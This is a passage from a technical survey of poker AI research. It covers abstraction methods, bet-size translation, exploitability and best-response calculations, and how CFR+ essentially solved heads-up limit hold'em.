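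In tests by Billings and colleagues, PsOpti1 beat every other program, winning 47 mbb/g against Alberta's older program, Poki. It also won 57 mbb/g against human volunteers over 46,479 hands, but lost 48 mbb/g to Gautam Rao, a leading online professional, over 7,030 hands. Results typically varied by about six big blinds per hand, which implies a standard error of roughly 72 mbb/g, so the match was too short to show who was better. Rao did much better after he stopped trying to pressure the program into folding. The researchers thought that an expert who understood the design could win 200 mbb/g or more.

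### Imperfect recall

CFR made it possible to solve one model covering all four betting rounds, but memory was still limited. With perfect recall and eight buckets per round, there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 bucket histories by the river, and most of the strategy's memory goes to distinguishing hands by how strong they were in earlier rounds.

In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues tried programs that discarded information from earlier rounds. One version discarded its old bucket at the start of each round and used the freed space to divide current hands into 64 buckets on the flop, 512 on the turn and 4,096 on the river. The abstraction stayed about the same size, at roughly 23 million information sets.

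In limit hold'em, forgetting alone made no measurable difference. The gain came from using the freed memory to describe the public cards. A strength score does not show whether a hand is strong because of its private cards or because of public cards that help both players, and good players bluff differently in the two cases. The researchers used k-means to sort flops into 20 categories. Their best program with these categories beat a perfect-recall program of similar size by 7 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 2.

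In no-limit, imperfect recall helped even without a larger abstraction. The imperfect-recall program beat a perfect-recall program of the same size by 327 mbb/g and one about five times larger by 134 mbb/g, with margins of error of up to 64 mbb/g. Waugh and colleagues suggested that all-in bets explain the difference, since the right response to one depends heavily on the hand's current strength. Imperfect-recall programs won the limit equilibrium event and the no-limit event at the 2008 competition.

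Forgetting voids CFR's guarantee and can also leave the smaller game without any equilibrium. In an example from the same paper, player 1 chooses left or right and tells player 2, who can either continue or quit and lose one point. If player 2 continues, they forget the direction and must then name it. A correct answer wins two points and a wrong one loses ten.

Player 2 could quit after hearing "left" and otherwise answer "right", or do the reverse. Choosing between these plans by a coin flip would win half a point on average, whatever player 1 does. But a player who has forgotten the direction has also forgotten the coin flip. Without it, player 2 can guarantee no better than losing one point, while player 1 cannot hold player 2 below an average gain of half a point. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because an equilibrium would require these two numbers to be equal. CFR's averaging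 also fails here, because the average of the two plans sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Choosing and translating bet sizes

Every additional bet size multiplies the number of betting sequences, so no-limit abstractions often kept only two or three. The programs that Waugh and colleagues tested could bet the size of the pot, ten times the pot, or all their chips. Their opponents could bet any legal amount, so the programs had to treat a bet outside the abstraction as one of the sizes in it. If an opponent bet five chips into a pot of four, a program would probably treat this as a pot-sized bet of four.

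*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule that Andrew Gilpin and colleagues used in a 2007 competition entry. When a bet b falls between two known sizes a and c, the program treats it as a if b/a is smaller than c/b, and as c if c/b is smaller. If the known sizes are 100 and 1,000 chips, a bet of 300 has ratios of 3 and 3.33, so the program treats it as 100. A bet of 330 has ratios of 3.3 and 3.03, so the program treats it as 1,000.

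An opponent can profit from this sudden switch. Suppose on the river the opponent has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the program has a hand that beats only the worthless one. If the opponent bluffs with a bet of x times the pot, the opponent wins one pot when the program folds and loses x pots when the program calls. Bluffing breaks even if the program calls with probability 1/(1 + x). The program should therefore call a pot-sized bet half the time and a bet of ten times the pot one time in eleven.

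Against a bet of 300, the program should call one time in four, but it treats the bet as 100 and calls half the time. An opponent who makes this bet with unbeatable hands wins an average of 100 + 1/2 × 300 = 250 chips, instead of the 175 they would win if the program called correctly. Against a bet of 330, the program calls only one time in eleven. A bluff of that size wins 100 chips ten times in eleven and loses 330 once, for an average profit of about 61 chips.

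In 2013 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a randomized rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, that avoids the sudden switch. With all sizes measured in pots, the program treats a bet x between known sizes A and B as A with probability:

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Otherwise, it treats the bet as B. For the bet of 300, A is 1, B is 10 and x is 3, so the probability of treating it as A is (7 × 2)/(9 × 4), or about 0.39. The program then calls half the time in 39% of cases and one time in eleven in the other 61%, for an overall rate of exactly one in four. In this simplified situation, the formula gives the correct calling rate for any bet between the two sizes. It isn't guaranteed to do so in full hold'em, which is more complicated.

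Even a good mapping leaves the program with the wrong pot size. If the pot is 100 chips and the program calls a bet of 300 that it has treated as 100, the real pot is now 700, but the program continues with a strategy computed for a pot of 300.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

Researchers generally expected that less abstraction would produce a stronger strategy, and early competition results seemed to support this. Waugh and colleagues tested the idea in Leduc hold'em, which uses a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card before a single public card appears.

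The researchers gave player 1 and the opponent different abstractions, solved the resulting game, and calculated how exploitable player 1's strategy was in real Leduc hold'em. Except where a player used the full game, the only information each abstraction kept about the public card was whether it paired the player's own card. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet (two chips) because Leduc has no blinds.

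| Private cards player 1 can tell apart | Private cards the opponent can tell apart | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 755.8 |
| King from the rest | King from the rest | 272.2 |
| All three | All three | 359.9 |
| Full game | All three | 491.0 |
| None | Full game | 219.3 |
| All three | Full game | 55.2 |

Allowing both players to distinguish jacks from queens made player 1's strategy worse, raising its exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Searching for the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game lowered this only to 357.7. Adding a betting option caused the same problem in a no-limit version of Leduc. Exploitability was 238.0 thousandths of a one-chip bet when both players could only go all-in, and it rose to 373.3 when both could also make a pot-sized bet.

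They explained the effect with a small game in which player 1 chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the numbers are player 1's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If an abstraction allows only row B and column c, player 1 plays B and wins at least 5 in the full game. If a finer abstraction adds row A, player 1 switches to A because it wins 8 against column c. But player 1 then wins nothing if the opponent plays column d, which a real opponent can choose and the abstract opponent cannot.

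Waugh and colleagues also proved that if the opponent plays the full game during training, refining player 1's abstraction never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable. The last two rows of the Leduc table illustrate this. In hold'em, though, storing a complete strategy for even one unrestricted player seemed impractical.

### Strategy grafting

Another way to get a more detailed strategy was to solve parts of the game separately. Earlier attempts had run into trouble because the resulting strategies did not work well together. Strategies that each hide a player's cards well within one part of the game can still reveal them when combined, for instance if an opponent can tell which one the program is using.

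In *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Bard and Bowling first computed a base strategy for the whole game in an ordinary abstraction. They then divided the player's decisions into parts and solved each part again in finer detail. While they solved each part, the player followed the base strategy everywhere else, but the opponent could adapt throughout the game. Finally, they combined the new solutions, which they called grafts.

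A grafted strategy provably does at least as well as its base against the opponent the base was solved for, apart from a small error that grows with the number of grafts. The proof requires either knowing the opponent's abstraction or solving the game with an unrestricted opponent. Neither is realistic in a competition, so the guarantee does not apply there.

In Leduc hold'em, the grafts improved results against similar programs but made the strategy easier to exploit. One base strategy had an exploitability of 247 thousandths of a small bet, and its two grafted versions had 466 and 509, about as bad as the 500 lost by folding every hand. Yet both beat the base strategy. In limit hold'em, a grafted strategy beat its base by 14.5 mbb/g and beat a strategy from a single abstraction 2.5 times the size of the base's by 2.1 mbb/g, with margins of error between 0.8 and 1.6. The grafted program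 came second and fourth in two limit events at the 2009 competition.

### Overfitting in limit hold'em

In 2011 Johanson and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in full limit hold'em, so they could check whether larger abstractions made strategies more exploitable there, as had happened in Leduc. They tested four ways of making buckets, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies in all four. The problem did not appear to be common in the abstractions that competitors used.

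The researchers also found that running CFR for longer could make a strategy more exploitable in the real game, even as it got steadily closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game. With ten buckets per round, exploitability in the real game fell quickly to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on 48 processor cores, then slowly rose to 305. In an imperfect-recall abstraction of the same size, it fell to 241 and then rose to 289. The researchers compared this to overfitting in machine learning, where a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

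Solving a game with slightly altered payoffs could produce a less exploitable strategy. When researchers added 4% to the winner's payoff in one abstraction, the resulting strategy's exploitability in real hold'em fell from 267 to 261 mbb/g. They suggested that the change might mask some of the errors that abstraction introduced.

### Training against an unrestricted opponent

These results suggested that abstractions could contain better strategies than CFR was finding in them. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) developed CFR-BR, an algorithm to find the least exploitable strategy that an abstraction can represent. CFR-BR uses the earlier theorem by leaving the opponent unrestricted.

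Running ordinary CFR for such an opponent would take about 140 terabytes of memory. The basic version of CFR-BR avoids this by having the opponent play a best response to the program's current strategy in every iteration, so nothing about the opponent's play has to be stored between iterations. The average strategies still approach an equilibrium because a best response never has positive regret. But even with a fast method, computing a full best response took 76 days of processor time, far too long to repeat in every iteration.

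The practical version splits the game after the flop betting. For the first two rounds, the algorithm stores a full strategy for the opponent and updates it with CFR. In each iteration, it samples a set of flop and turn cards, computes the opponent's best response for the rest of the hand, updates the program's strategy, and discards the best response. The opponent then needs only about one gigabyte of memory, even with 48 processor cores each working on a different deal.

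CFR-BR found much less exploitable strategies in the same abstractions:

| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round, perfect recall | 57 million | 305 mbb/g | 93 mbb/g |
| 9,000 buckets per round, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289 mbb/g | 61 mbb/g |
| Alberta's 2011 competition abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104 mbb/g | 37 mbb/g |

The paper gives 41 mbb/g for the largest abstraction, and Johanson reports that the run reached 37 after publication. Even an abstraction with three buckets per round, whose strategy would fit on a floppy disk, reached 176 mbb/g.

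CFR-BR strategies were less exploitable than CFR strategies from the same abstractions but lost matches against them, by 24 to 26 mbb/g with ten buckets and by 17 to 19 mbb/g with 9,000. An equilibrium of the abstract game at least ties on average with any other strategy in that abstraction. CFR-BR gives up some of this performance within the abstraction to protect against opponents who can use distinctions that the abstraction leaves out.

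The algorithm also let researchers compare abstractions more fairly, by finding the best strategy each one allowed. Among imperfect-recall abstractions of nearly equal size, Johanson measured 86 mbb/g for buckets based on ranked hand strength and 65 for buckets made with k-means.

The Alberta group hoped that CFR-BR could reduce exploitability to 1 mbb/g, close enough to equilibrium to call limit hold'em solved. In 2012 they tried an abstraction that lost no information until the river and then used about two million buckets. The computation used about two terabytes of memory and 1,024 processor cores. Exploitability fell to 26.6 mbb/g, and Johanson estimated that a longer run might have reached 25. The group concluded that their abstraction technique could not reach 1 mbb/g at their target game size.

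## Exploitability: measuring a strategy against its worst opponent

A match result depends on the opponent. If every program in a competition shares a weakness, their matches may never reveal it. Exploitability avoids this problem because researchers can calculate the best response to a strategy from the strategy alone.

### The formula

A program has one strategy for each seat, σ₁ and σ₂. Let b₂(σ₁) be the best response to the first and b₁(σ₂) the best response to the second, and let u₁ and u₂ be the average winnings of the players in seats 1 and 2. Johanson and colleagues give the formula:

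exploitability = [u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂)] / 2

A strategy's exploitability is the amount a best response wins against it, averaged over both seats. Within one seat, it is how far the strategy's worst result falls below the value of the game for that seat. Nobody knew the value of limit hold'em in 2011, but the average can be calculated without it because the two seats' values are negatives of each other and cancel.

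Suppose a Kuhn poker player always passes and folds to every bet. An opponent who always bets wins one chip per hand from either seat. The value of the first seat is −1/18 of a chip, so the player loses 17/18 of a chip more than necessary there and 19/18 more than necessary in the second seat. The average is one chip, which matches the formula.

The shortfall in each seat is never negative, so exploitability is zero only if both shortfalls are zero, which means the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The formula therefore measures distance from equilibrium without requiring a known equilibrium. Some papers report NashConv, which leaves out the division by two.

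Computing a best response is much easier than solving a game. One side's strategy is fixed and known, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hand that side could hold. The calculation works back from the end of the game and picks the action with the highest average result at each information set. The best response doesn't need to randomize, and computing it takes only one pass through the game, whereas CFR needs many.

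### From ten years to one day

Limit hold'em seemed too large to traverse even once. Johanson and colleagues put its size at 9.17 × 10^17 game states, about three times Johanson's later count, and estimated that visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states per second. Before their work, nobody had measured the exploitability of any nontrivial strategy in the annual competition. With four changes, they reduced the calculation to 76 days of processor time.

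The conventional method goes through the game from the best responder's point of view. It looks up the opponent's action probabilities again for each hand the responder might hold, even though the opponent cannot see that hand and plays the same way regardless. The new method follows the tree of public events, which are the bets and the face-up cards. It carries a probability for each hand the opponent could have down the tree, and returns a value for each hand the responder could have on the way back. A single lookup can then replace up to 1,326. Strategies take up many gigabytes and lookups are slow, so this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster, by the researchers' estimate.

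The next change sped up showdowns. Comparing every pair of hands the players could hold takes more than a million steps. But the result depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the method first sorts the hands by strength. Suppose the opponent has four possible hands, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 from weakest to strongest. If the responder's hand ties with the second, it beats hands with a total probability of 0.1 and loses to hands with a total of 0.6. If it ties with the third, these totals become 0.4 and 0.2. Moving up the ranking only requires updating the two totals, so the work grows in proportion to the number of hands rather than its square.

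The totals must exclude opposing hands that share a card with the responder's hand, since two players cannot hold the same card. For each of the responder's hands, the method subtracts the opposing hands that contain its first card and those that contain its second. It then adds back the one hand that contains both, which was subtracted twice. The result is exact, and evaluating showdowns this way was 7.7 times faster.

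Merging equivalent suits made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Merging gives the right answer only if the strategy is also the same for the merged hands.

Finally, the researchers divided the work among processors. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 different flops when those that differ only by swapping suits are counted as one. That makes 12,285 separate calculations for each seat, or 24,570 in total. Each took about four and a half minutes, so the whole job took just over a day on 72 processors. Combining the results took less than a minute.

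### Exact results for limit programs

Some simple strategies provide a scale for comparison. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, always calling is exploitable for 1,163, and always raising is exploitable for 3,698. Choosing between calling and raising by a coin flip is exploitable for 2,407. In 2007, a poster on a poker forum had independently calculated a matching figure for always raising.

With the help of the other teams, Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. The table also shows how each program did against Rockhopper, because Rockhopper had won the event that eliminated the weakest programs in rounds. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

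| 2010 program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, elimination version | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean, total-winnings version | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Alberta's Hyperborean despite being more than twice as exploitable. Four other programs finished within 9 mbb/g of Rockhopper, although their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. The matches did not show how far any of these programs was from equilibrium.

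PULPO won the event decided by total winnings. Unlike the other programs, it did not aim for equilibrium. It never randomized, which made it more exploitable but helped it win more from weak programs. Johanson's thesis reports that PULPO won 125 mbb/g from Littlerock, while the less exploitable Hyperborean won 70 and Rockhopper won 77 (all ±5).

Johanson repeated the exercise with four programs from 2012:

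| 2012 program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 91 | – |
| Hyperborean | 106 | −4 ± 3 |
| ZBot | 249 | −21 ± 4 |
| Littlerock | 324 | −18 ± 3 |

That year the least exploitable program, Eric Jackson's Slumbot, also won both events. The lowest exploitability had fallen by a third in two years, but it was still well above the 50 mbb/g that a professional aims to win.

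### Why matches can hide large weaknesses

In Kuhn poker, a strategy can have a serious weakness and lose nothing because of it against an equilibrium opponent. Suppose player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy but always folds the queen to a bet, instead of calling once in three. The average result against any equilibrium strategy for player 1 stays the same. Player 1's bluffs with the jack succeed more often, but bets with the king win less because the queen no longer calls, and the two effects cancel out.

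An opponent who knows about the mistake can bluff with every jack and pass with every king. Player 1 then wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, a gain of 1/6 of a chip. An equilibrium player does not make this adjustment.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured a similar gap in Leduc hold'em. They trained a neural network with a standard reinforcement learning method and played it against a strategy very close to equilibrium. The network lost 0.72 chips per game, 30% of the roughly 2.39 it would have lost to a best response. It was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing actions at random.

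A best response finds every profitable deviation at every information set and adds up the gains. Most of the competition programs could miss such weaknesses because they tried to approximate an equilibrium and did not look for a particular opponent's mistakes. Human opponents can miss most of these weaknesses too. Polaris beat professionals in 2008 with a set of strategies exploitable for 227 to 264 mbb/g, a level that Johanson called "shockingly exploitable by human standards".

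### Local best response in no-limit

No-limit hold'em is too large for even an accelerated best-response computation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a test that needs less computation. It plays ordinary hands against a program but can look up the program's probability of taking each action with each hand.

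Local best response starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the program's range, the exact probability of each hand it could hold.

When it has to act, local best response assumes that nobody will bet again after the current decision. It deals out every possible set of remaining public cards to find w, its chance of winning a showdown against the range. The value of calling, compared with folding, is:

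value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

For a bet of b chips beyond the call, it adds up the probabilities of the hands the program would fold to get f, the chance of a fold. It then removes those hands from the range and calculates a new chance of winning, w′:

value of betting = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + b)]

Local best response takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero. Suppose it has a worthless hand on the river, the pot is 100 chips, and there is no bet to call. If the program would fold 60% of its range to a bet of 100, bluffing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips, so local best response bets.

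Apart from sampling error, the average winnings of local best response are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Local best response plays by the rules and sees no hidden cards, so on average it cannot win more than a true best response. It can win much less because it looks only one action ahead.

Local best response can miss much of what a true best response would win, as it does against a program that always calls. The best response to that program waits for all five public cards and goes all-in when it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call until the turn, and nothing when they allowed it only to fold or call.

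They then tested two versions of Hyperborean and the programs that had come second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They played each hand from both seats and varied which bets local best response could make. In the results labelled "last two rounds", local best response only checked or called before the turn. The figures are in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
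|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold or call, last two rounds | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Bets in the program's own abstraction, last two rounds | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
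| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Every program could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Yet in the competition, every match among the top three had been decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although the largest bound for Act1 was lower than Slumbot's.

These bounds are a poor way to rank programs because they depend heavily on the options given to local best response. With 56 bet sizes, the bound for the 2014 Hyperborean was 574 mbb/g when local best response could bet in every round and 4,675 mbb/g when it could bet only in the last two.

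The researchers could not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8. They expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to meet the competition's limit on disk space.

The results also helped separate the effects of the two kinds of abstraction. Local best response won more than 4,700 mbb/g from both versions of Hyperborean using only bets in the programs' own abstractions. Those bets needed no translation, so Lisý and Bowling attributed the losses to the grouping of hands.

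A program that distinguishes every hand can still be highly exploitable. One such program considered only pot-sized and all-in bets, in a game with stacks of 100 big blinds. Local best response lost 536 mbb/g to it when limited to the same bets, while a full best response with those bets showed an exploitability of 90 mbb/g. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g. Randomized bet translation lowered this only to 1,981 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 224.

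Local best response later found no positive lower bound at all for DeepStack, which computed its strategy during play.

### Learned best responses and newer bounds

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. Once the program's strategy is fixed, finding a best response is a single-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Their method trains a neural network to estimate how good each situation is and combines it with a search several moves ahead. The search samples the opponent's hidden cards according to their probabilities under the strategy being tested.

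They compared the two methods on simple hold'em strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The paper describes the game as no-limit, but its exact values match limit hold'em. Converted from NashConv to exploitability in mbb/g, the results were:

| Strategy | Exact | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always call | 1,165 | 1,155 | 805 |
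| Random actions | 4,400 | 2,845 | 4,355 |

Local best response does well against a player who always calls because that is close to what it assumes will happen. It does much worse against random play, where looking further ahead helps. Learning a best response works in games other than poker, but it is slow. In Leduc hold'em, an exact best response took 30 microseconds to compute and the learned one took 150 seconds.

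*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes a method that finds the best response to a program's known strategy over the next few actions and estimates the value of later play as if both players would then follow an equilibrium. Against a newer version of Slumbot, it won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g, compared with 1,388 ± 150 for local best response and 1,259 (no margin of error given) for the learned method. All three results are far below the 4,020 found for the 2016 version but still above what a player would lose by folding every hand. The drop suggests that Slumbot had improved but doesn't prove it, because these figures are only lower bounds on exploitability.

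In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (September 2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm trained a neural network for no-limit hold'em through self-play, without grouping hands or fixing a list of bet sizes. It was about as strong as Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g over 900,000 hands. Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g to it, so the test gave a negative lower bound on exploitability. That adds no information, because exploitability is never below zero. The program might be close to equilibrium, or it might have weaknesses that this test can't find, as the program that distinguished every hand did.

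Calculating exploitability exactly remains practical mostly in small games or in games whose structure allows shortcuts, such as limit hold'em. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) could calculate exact exploitability only for games with up to about 100,000 information states.

### Limits of exploitability as a measure of strength

Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the program's probabilities at every information set. Limit hold'em has far too many information sets for anyone to learn all these probabilities by playing. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without this knowledge was unlikely to win the full 135 mbb/g from even their least exploitable 2010 program. An opponent can still discover a broad weakness, such as folding too often to large bets, but cannot use it to win more on average than the program's exploitability.

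Exploitability also does not show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, in which a strong player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win.

Low exploitability also doesn't show how much a program wins from weak players. Between 2007 and 2009, Alberta's programs played limit hold'em for play money on the website Poker Academy Online. Three versions of Polaris won between 120 and 155 mbb/g, each ± 14. The researchers then used a million of these hands to build a strategy aimed at the site's players, and it won 341 ± 59 mbb/g over 35,839 hands. Johanson warns that this was not a controlled experiment, since the new program may have faced different opponents.

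Researchers can calculate the most that any strategy could win against a given opponent and report a program's winnings as a share of that maximum. *AlphaExploitem* does this for simple opponents in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. The best strategy against a Leduc player who acts at random wins 2.375 big blinds per hand.

A program that tries to win more from weak opponents usually becomes more exploitable, but the increase can be small. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed a Leduc strategy on the assumption that the opponent follows a known flawed strategy half the time and otherwise plays as well as possible. Against one opponent, this captured 46% of the gain available to a best response, with 6% of the best response's exploitability. They also developed a program that calculates each new strategy's exact exploitability before using it and rejects any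 strategy above a set limit.

With three or more players, exploitability loses most of its meaning, because an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to at least break even on average. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, since anyone who switched would lose two chips, and so is everyone choosing tails. But a player who chooses heads while the others choose tails loses two chips, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies. Flipping a coin doesn't help either, because a player who does so loses an average of one chip against two opponents who always match each other.

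Researchers can still measure how much one player could gain while the others keep to fixed strategies. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate best-response agent for each seat in a three-player version. Against more advanced versions of Solly, these agents won about 0.25 units per round. That is how much a single opponent learned to win, and Solly might lose more if both opponents changed their play.

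## How heads-up limit hold'em was essentially solved

The Alberta group's 2012 CFR-BR strategy had an exploitability of 37 mbb/g in limit hold'em, and the group had concluded that abstraction could not bring this down to 1 mbb/g. The alternative was to run a version of CFR on the full game. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had written that nobody was close to solving full-scale poker and that probably nobody ever would be. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced a strategy for full heads-up limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. They named the program that plays it Cepheus.

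### Memory and computation

Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after suit symmetries are removed, with 3.589 × 10^13 actions across them. CFR stores two numbers for each action, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. Johanson calculated in 2013 that this would take 523 terabytes of memory at eight bytes per number, counting a terabyte as 2^40 bytes. Bowling and colleagues give 262 terabytes because they assume four bytes per number. Storing only the finished strategy, at one byte per action, would take 33 terabytes.

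Computing time was the other obstacle. The largest simplified hold'em game that anyone had solved with CFR had 38 billion information sets, and the full game has about 360 times as many. In the group's experience, the computation needed grew at least in proportion to the size of the game.

Tammelin supplied the main idea for each problem: a faster algorithm called CFR+, and a way to compress the numbers it stores.

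### How CFR+ treats negative regret

CFR's total regret for an action can fall far below zero, and the action then has to earn all of that back before the algorithm tries it again. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, replaced the total with a value Q that never goes below zero:

Qᵗ(I, a) = max(0, Qᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a))

Here rᵗ(I, a) is the regret from iteration t alone. The next strategy chooses each action with probability proportional to its Q. Tammelin called this rule regret-matching+.

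Suppose an action has a total regret of −4 under CFR, while another action at the same information set has positive regret. The opponent's play then changes, and the neglected action gains 1 in every iteration:

| Iterations since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret under CFR | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Q under CFR+ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

CFR first plays the action in the sixth iteration after the change, and CFR+ plays it in the second.

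This is why player 2 kept calling with the queen in the earlier Kuhn poker run after player 1 had stopped bluffing. If player 1 had played the same way against CFR+, Q after four iterations would have been 1/12 for calling and 1/18 for folding. Player 2 would then have folded the queen two times in five in the next iteration.

CFR+ differs from the original CFR in other ways too. It updates the players in turn, so player 2's regrets reflect the strategy player 1 has just adopted. When it averages the strategies, it gives iteration t a weight of t, so later iterations count more. It goes through the entire game tree in every iteration, whereas most large CFR computations used sampling.

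Tammelin tested CFR+ on one-card poker with decks of various sizes and on a no-limit hold'em subgame with three bet sizes. In both, it needed less than a tenth of the iterations that CFR did. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, found similar gains in games unlike poker. One was a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. The others were ten games in which each player picks one of 1,000 actions and the payoffs are random numbers:

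| Game | Target exploitability | Iterations of CFR | Iterations of CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random games | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |

CFR+ had its largest advantage where the target was strictest, and solving limit hold'em required a very accurate strategy.

### What the proofs cover

Tammelin and colleagues proved that regret-matching+ has the same regret bound as ordinary regret matching, and that the weighted average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The guaranteed error still shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations. The best known bound for CFR+ is twice as large as the one for CFR, so the bounds do not explain why CFR+ is faster.

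Tammelin and colleagues offered a partial explanation. Ordinary regret compares a player with the best single action in hindsight, but they used a stricter comparison with a player who could change actions up to k − 1 times. Under regret-matching+, regret against such a player is at most k times the ordinary bound, so the average still falls toward zero. Under ordinary regret matching, the average may never fall toward zero, even if only one change is allowed. This fits the intuition that CFR+ gains most when the best action suddenly changes.

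The convergence proof was mistaken because it relied on a standard theorem that low regret for both players means a near-equilibrium, and that theorem assumes both players update at the same time. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm found a counterexample with alternating updates. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if both choose 1. Suppose both alternate between 0 and 1. Because player 1 updates first, the algorithm always computes player 2's regrets against player 1's next choice, which is the opposite of player 2's current one. Neither player has any regret, but player 2's average strategy chooses 1 half the time, so a player 1 who always chose 1 would win half a point per game against it. Player 2 could avoid any loss by always choosing 0.

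Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) repaired the proof in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*. They showed that with alternating updates, the usual bound needs an extra term, which measures how much each of player 1's new strategies improves on the last one against player 2's current strategy. They proved that CFR and CFR+ never produce a new strategy that does worse in this comparison, so the extra term cannot make the bound worse and the original guarantee holds. The counterexample breaks this condition because player 1 repeatedly switches to a worse action.

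All these guarantees concern the average strategy. In practice, researchers noticed that the current strategy of CFR+ also approached equilibrium, often faster than the average did. The Cepheus team therefore used the strategy from the final iteration as their solution. They had also computed an average strategy for part of the project, but discarded it after finding it more exploitable.

Nobody had proved that the current strategy must converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) later showed in experiments that it can fail to converge under regret-matching+ in a small matrix game. The paper also proves that regret-matching+ does converge if the game has a strict equilibrium, where any player who alone changes strategy does worse. Equilibria in which players mix equally good actions, like those of Kuhn poker, are not strict.

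This gap in the theory does not affect the result for Cepheus, because the team measured the final strategy's exploitability directly with the accelerated best-response calculation. The calculation's result does not depend on how the strategy was found, and the team had checked the calculation on small games and against independent results for simple hold'em strategies.

### Compressing the regrets

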